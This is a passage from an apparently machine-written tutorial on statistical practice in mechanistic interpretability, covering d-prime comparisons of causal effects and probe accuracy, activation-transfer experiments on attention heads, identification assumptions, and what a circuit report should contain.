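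The probe result is so close to the significance threshold that whether it passes depends on whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. The lower end of the 90% interval is 0.003, just above zero, so a one-sided test would give p = 0.04 and pass. A two-sided test is the better choice because a correct circuit can have a negative advantage, and a researcher would want to know about it. Switching to the one-sided test after seeing the result would double the false-positive rate in the direction of interest.

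The evidence supports the causal difference and leaves the decodability difference unresolved. It doesn't show that the two groups are equally decodable, since the interval includes an advantage of ten percentage points. To claim equality, the researcher would have to decide in advance the largest advantage that is too small to matter, say 0.02, and then show that the whole 90% interval lies between −0.02 and 0.02. Even 26 heads in each group would be too few. With the same spread among heads, the interval would extend about 0.03 on either side of the estimate, so it would exceed those limits even if the observed advantage were exactly zero.

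Testing more heads could, however, settle whether probes are more accurate on the circuit. With 26 heads in each group, the same 5-point advantage would be significant, and the circuit would pass both halves of the test. Until then, a fair summary would be: "The circuit's heads had larger causal effects than the other heads (d′ = 1.7). Probes were 5 points more accurate on the circuit's heads (90% interval 0 to 10), but this estimate is too imprecise to establish a difference."

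### Putting both halves on one scale

A d-prime of 1.7 and an advantage of 5 percentage points are hard to compare directly. With one probe per head, the researcher can compute d-prime for the probe accuracies in the same way as for the effects. The invented accuracies average 0.86 and 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.06 in each group, so

d′ = (0.86 − 0.81) / 0.06 = 0.83.

The probe result corresponds to an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.88 for the causal effects. Measured by d-prime, the circuit appears to differ from the rest of the network about twice as much in causal effect as in decodability, but the samples are too small to be sure. Assuming normal distributions, the 90% intervals for d-prime are roughly 1.1 to 2.3 for the causal effects and 0.1 to 1.6 for the probes. If the two estimates are independent, their difference is about 0.85, with an interval from −0.1 to 1.8. So although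 one half of the test passed and the other didn't, the data don't establish that the circuit differs more in causal effect than in decodability.

For a fair comparison, both d-primes should use the same heads. The causal d-prime compares 26 heads with all the other heads, whereas the probe d-prime uses a matched control set, so the researcher should recompute the causal d-prime with that control set.

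Test-set noise also lowers the d-prime for probe accuracy. If each accuracy comes from 200 test prompts, sampling noise alone has a standard deviation of about 0.027. Removing it leaves a true standard deviation of 0.054 among heads and raises d-prime from 0.83 to 0.93.

A ceiling on accuracy has the opposite effect. If the accuracies averaged 0.990 and 0.985 with a standard deviation of 0.004, d-prime would be 1.25 for an advantage of only half a percentage point. Any report of d-prime should therefore include the raw accuracies.

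### Correlating effect with probe accuracy

A circuit can pass both parts of the test even if the heads with large effects are not the heads from which the label is easy to decode. If half of its heads have large effects and ordinary probe accuracy, while the other half have small effects and high accuracy, both averages will exceed those of the controls. Correlating effect with accuracy across heads would reveal this.

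The correlation between causal effect and decoding accuracy has to be computed within layers, because both change with depth. If heads in layer 2 have effects near 0.02 and accuracies near 0.60, and heads in layer 9 have effects near 0.20 and accuracies near 0.85, pooling the two layers gives a strong positive correlation even when effect and accuracy are unrelated within each layer. Subtracting the layer's average effect and average accuracy from each head's values removes this problem. The researcher can then correlate the remainders across all heads and test the result by shuffling the accuracies among the heads of each layer.

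A single layer of GPT-2 small has only 12 heads, so a correlation between causal effect and decodability within one layer would have to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. Combining all 12 layers after subtracting each layer's averages lowers this threshold to about 0.17. Rank correlation is preferable because a few heads usually have much larger effects than the rest.

*LAWFUL* (2026) probes a radar model for the speed at which points move toward or away from the sensor, and lists each component's probe *R*² alongside its causal effects. For the six circuit heads in one attention block, the rank correlation between *R*² and the effect of removing the head is −0.03. Six heads can't establish much, but there is no sign here that the more readable heads matter more. The individual heads had *R*² between 0.04 and 0.21, while a probe on the circuit's heads together reached 0.76.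 The information was evidently spread across heads, so correlating the heads' separate accuracies with their effects may miss much of what the circuit carries.

### A stress test of attention heads

Even if a circuit passes both halves of the test and the same heads are responsible for both results, it doesn't follow that the model uses the decoded information, that no other set of heads would pass, or that the heads carry out the step they are named after. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested the last of these inferences. If a head's output carries an instruction such as "add", copying that output into a prompt that asks for subtraction should make the model add.

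Quirke studied three instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts covered five kinds of calculation (arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates, and clock times), with factual questions as a control. Each kind had 25 prompts.

The first step was to zero each head and look for heads whose removal harmed one kind of prompt more than any other. The five most selective heads for each model and kind of prompt formed a set. Of these 18 sets, 13 were cleanly selective, two also harmed other prompts when removed, and three failed.

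Linear classifiers then identified the kind of prompt from the joined outputs of a set of heads, with 76% to 93% accuracy. In a third step, Quirke ablated heads and restored their original outputs at either the prompt's tokens or the answer's tokens, but not both. Many heads mattered mainly while the model processed the prompt, which is where one would expect a signal about which operation to perform.

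In the final step, the transfer, Quirke copied a head's output from a source prompt into a target prompt that asked for the opposite operation, and measured whether the source prompt's answer became more likely. One control used a source that asked for the same operation as the target, another used a source with the same answer but a different operation, and a third copied the target's own output back into it. A successful transfer had to change which answer the model ranked first, and do so more than the controls did.

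The most instructive failure was on clock times in Qwen. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 for other kinds of prompt. Restoring the leading head at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. Copying that head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 1.209, but the same-operation control raised it by even more, 1.338. The head was therefore carrying over something general about the source prompt, not the instruction to add.

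| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired at the prompt | Change in log-probability of the source's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | L0H0 | 82% | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | L8H11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | L6H4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 102% | +0.001 |

One head and a set of five heads from Mistral's comparison task changed the scores, but the controls changed them by similar amounts. None of the heads Quirke tested produced a clean transfer.

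The decodability evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The classifiers with accuracies of 76% to 93% identified the kind of prompt, but the transfer test concerned the operation within the prompt. Probes for the operation were much less accurate on the Mistral heads in that test, at 56% for the leading dates head and 4% for the leading comparison head. Since probes could barely decode the operation from these heads' outputs, it isn't surprising that copying the outputs failed to transfer it. Quirke also didn't compare the probes with probes on other heads, so these heads may have had no subnetwork probe advantage.

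A related experiment avoids this weakness. Quirke looked for the direction that separates addition from subtraction in Qwen when the operation is part of a longer calculation, (*a* ± *b*) × *c*. The operation was strongly decodable along this direction, but adding the direction to the residual stream never made the model give the other operation's answer. There were 32 trials each way (addition to subtraction and the reverse), so the true rate is probably below 11%. The result was the same for (*a* ± *b*) + *c*. In the multiplication form, the intervention hardly affected the output one of the two ways, so that half of the result is less informative. An attempt to repeat the experiment in Llama failed its preliminary checks.

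A failed transfer could also mean that the method is too weak to detect a real signal. When Quirke left the operation unspecified in Qwen's prompt and injected a direction known to encode the task, success rose from 27% to 80%. The same direction had no effect when the prompt specified the opposite operation. Quirke also trained three copies of a tiny transformer to add and subtract. One copy stored the operation compactly at one position, and injecting there overrode the instruction 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two copies had no such compact signal, so Quirke couldn't use them to test the method.

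The method can therefore work, but nobody has shown it overriding an explicit instruction in one of the large models. The full transfer test also covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and calculation. So Quirke claims only that the first three kinds of evidence don't establish that a head carries a reusable instruction, and leaves open whether any head does.

Transfer experiments need mismatched controls even when they appear to succeed. In Yavuz's two-step questions, inserting activations from the first step usually produced the intermediate answer. But inserting activations from an unrelated question also typically removed 85% to 92% of the logit difference. Part of the effect was therefore disruption, which would have weakened the original answer regardless of what the inserted activations represented.

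### The argument about identification

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) make the more general objection that scores such as recovery and ablation effect don't identify a mechanism unless researchers also state the assumptions that connect the score to the mechanism. A quantity is identified if unlimited evidence of the kind being collected would leave only one possible value. Adding prompts narrows a confidence interval but can't distinguish between two mechanisms that predict the same results.

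For activation patching, they list three assumptions: that the circuit contains every route by which the signal affects the answer, that patching doesn't open a route the model normally leaves unused, and that the task score captures the behavior in question. The second assumption can fail. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a direction can change a model's output through a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs, so a successful patch may not reveal the mechanism the model was using.

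In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) measured how much of the IOI score each of five circuits in GPT-2 small restored when patched into corrupted prompts. The circuits had between 3 and 13 heads, and all of them recovered 96% or 97%, with a margin of about half a percentage point. These estimates are precise enough to show that every circuit recovers more than 90% of the score, but they don't show whether the mechanism has three heads or thirteen. Asiaee states that the method addresses estimation, not identification. The same problem arises whenever several explanations meet the same criteria, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raises it for interpretability as a whole.

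Lin and Liu support their case with an audit of ten papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions informally. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but this is very weak evidence because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper has one. The coders also often disagreed about what counted as disclosure. The argument doesn't depend on these counts, since a claim can lack identification even if most papers discuss identification properly.

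The best reply is that some causal claims need far fewer assumptions than others. Economists worry about identification because they often can't assign the treatment themselves. An interpretability researcher chooses the intervention and can rerun the network on the same prompt with only that change. The experiment therefore directly measures the average effect of a specified ablation on a specified set of prompts, subject only to sampling error. The objection hardly affects the causal half of the two-part test, which makes a claim of this kind, but it does affect the further claim that the circuit is the mechanism behind the behavior.

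Joshi and colleagues are more demanding, arguing that claims about a single prompt, such as "without this head, the model would have answered differently", need stronger evidence than average effects. Such claims are easier to test in a network than in medicine, where nobody can give the same patient both treatments at the same moment. A network is deterministic once the input and the intervention are fixed, as Asiaee notes, so the researcher can ablate the head on that prompt and check whether the answer changes. But rerunning the network can't show what the head's output represents, which is the subject of most disputes about circuits.

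The causal half of the test is worth keeping even when the probe advantage is large, because probes cannot replace interventions. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves that if an intervention moves activations in a direction along which they never vary in the data, the observed activations and outputs can be compatible with any response to it. Two networks could match on every recorded prompt, produce identical probes, and still respond in opposite ways to the same edit.

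A more practical objection is that identification doesn't matter if a method works. Joshi and colleagues answer that methods that work on one set of prompts often fail on another. For example, edits to a model's knowledge can disappear when someone rephrases the question, and probes can lose accuracy on new kinds of text. Knowing a method's assumptions helps to predict such failures, but it can't replace testing on new prompts, which is a more direct way to find them.

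Lin and Liu acknowledge that disclosure could become boilerplate. Their most useful requirement is that authors test at least one core assumption or say what finding would count against it. In the two-part test, a researcher could compare zero ablation with resample ablation to check whether the damage comes from unusual activations, or ablate backup heads along with the circuit to look for missing routes.

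### What a report should contain

Fixing the claim in advance makes a real difference. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, set thresholds before generating the test data, and 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses then failed to meet them. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Choose an Instrument* likewise asks for thresholds before data collection, and recommends at least two ablation methods. A report of the two-part test should contain:

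- the circuit, how its discoverers chose it, and which prompts they used
- the claim under test (a difference on both measures, on at least one, or on each separately) and the thresholds, with the date they were fixed
- the task score, the held-out prompts, and results from at least two ablation methods
- every head's effect, the mean and standard deviation of each group, the formula for d-prime, and the AUROC and AUPRC
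- how the control sets were matched, how many there were, and whether they could include circuit heads
- the probe's label, token positions and training procedure, with real and control-task accuracy for both groups and for an untrained copy of the model
- the subnetwork probe advantage with its confidence interval, the number of heads behind it, and the smallest advantage that would matter
- the correlation between effect and probe accuracy within layers
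- the assumptions behind any claim that goes beyond the two measured differences, and a result that would count against each
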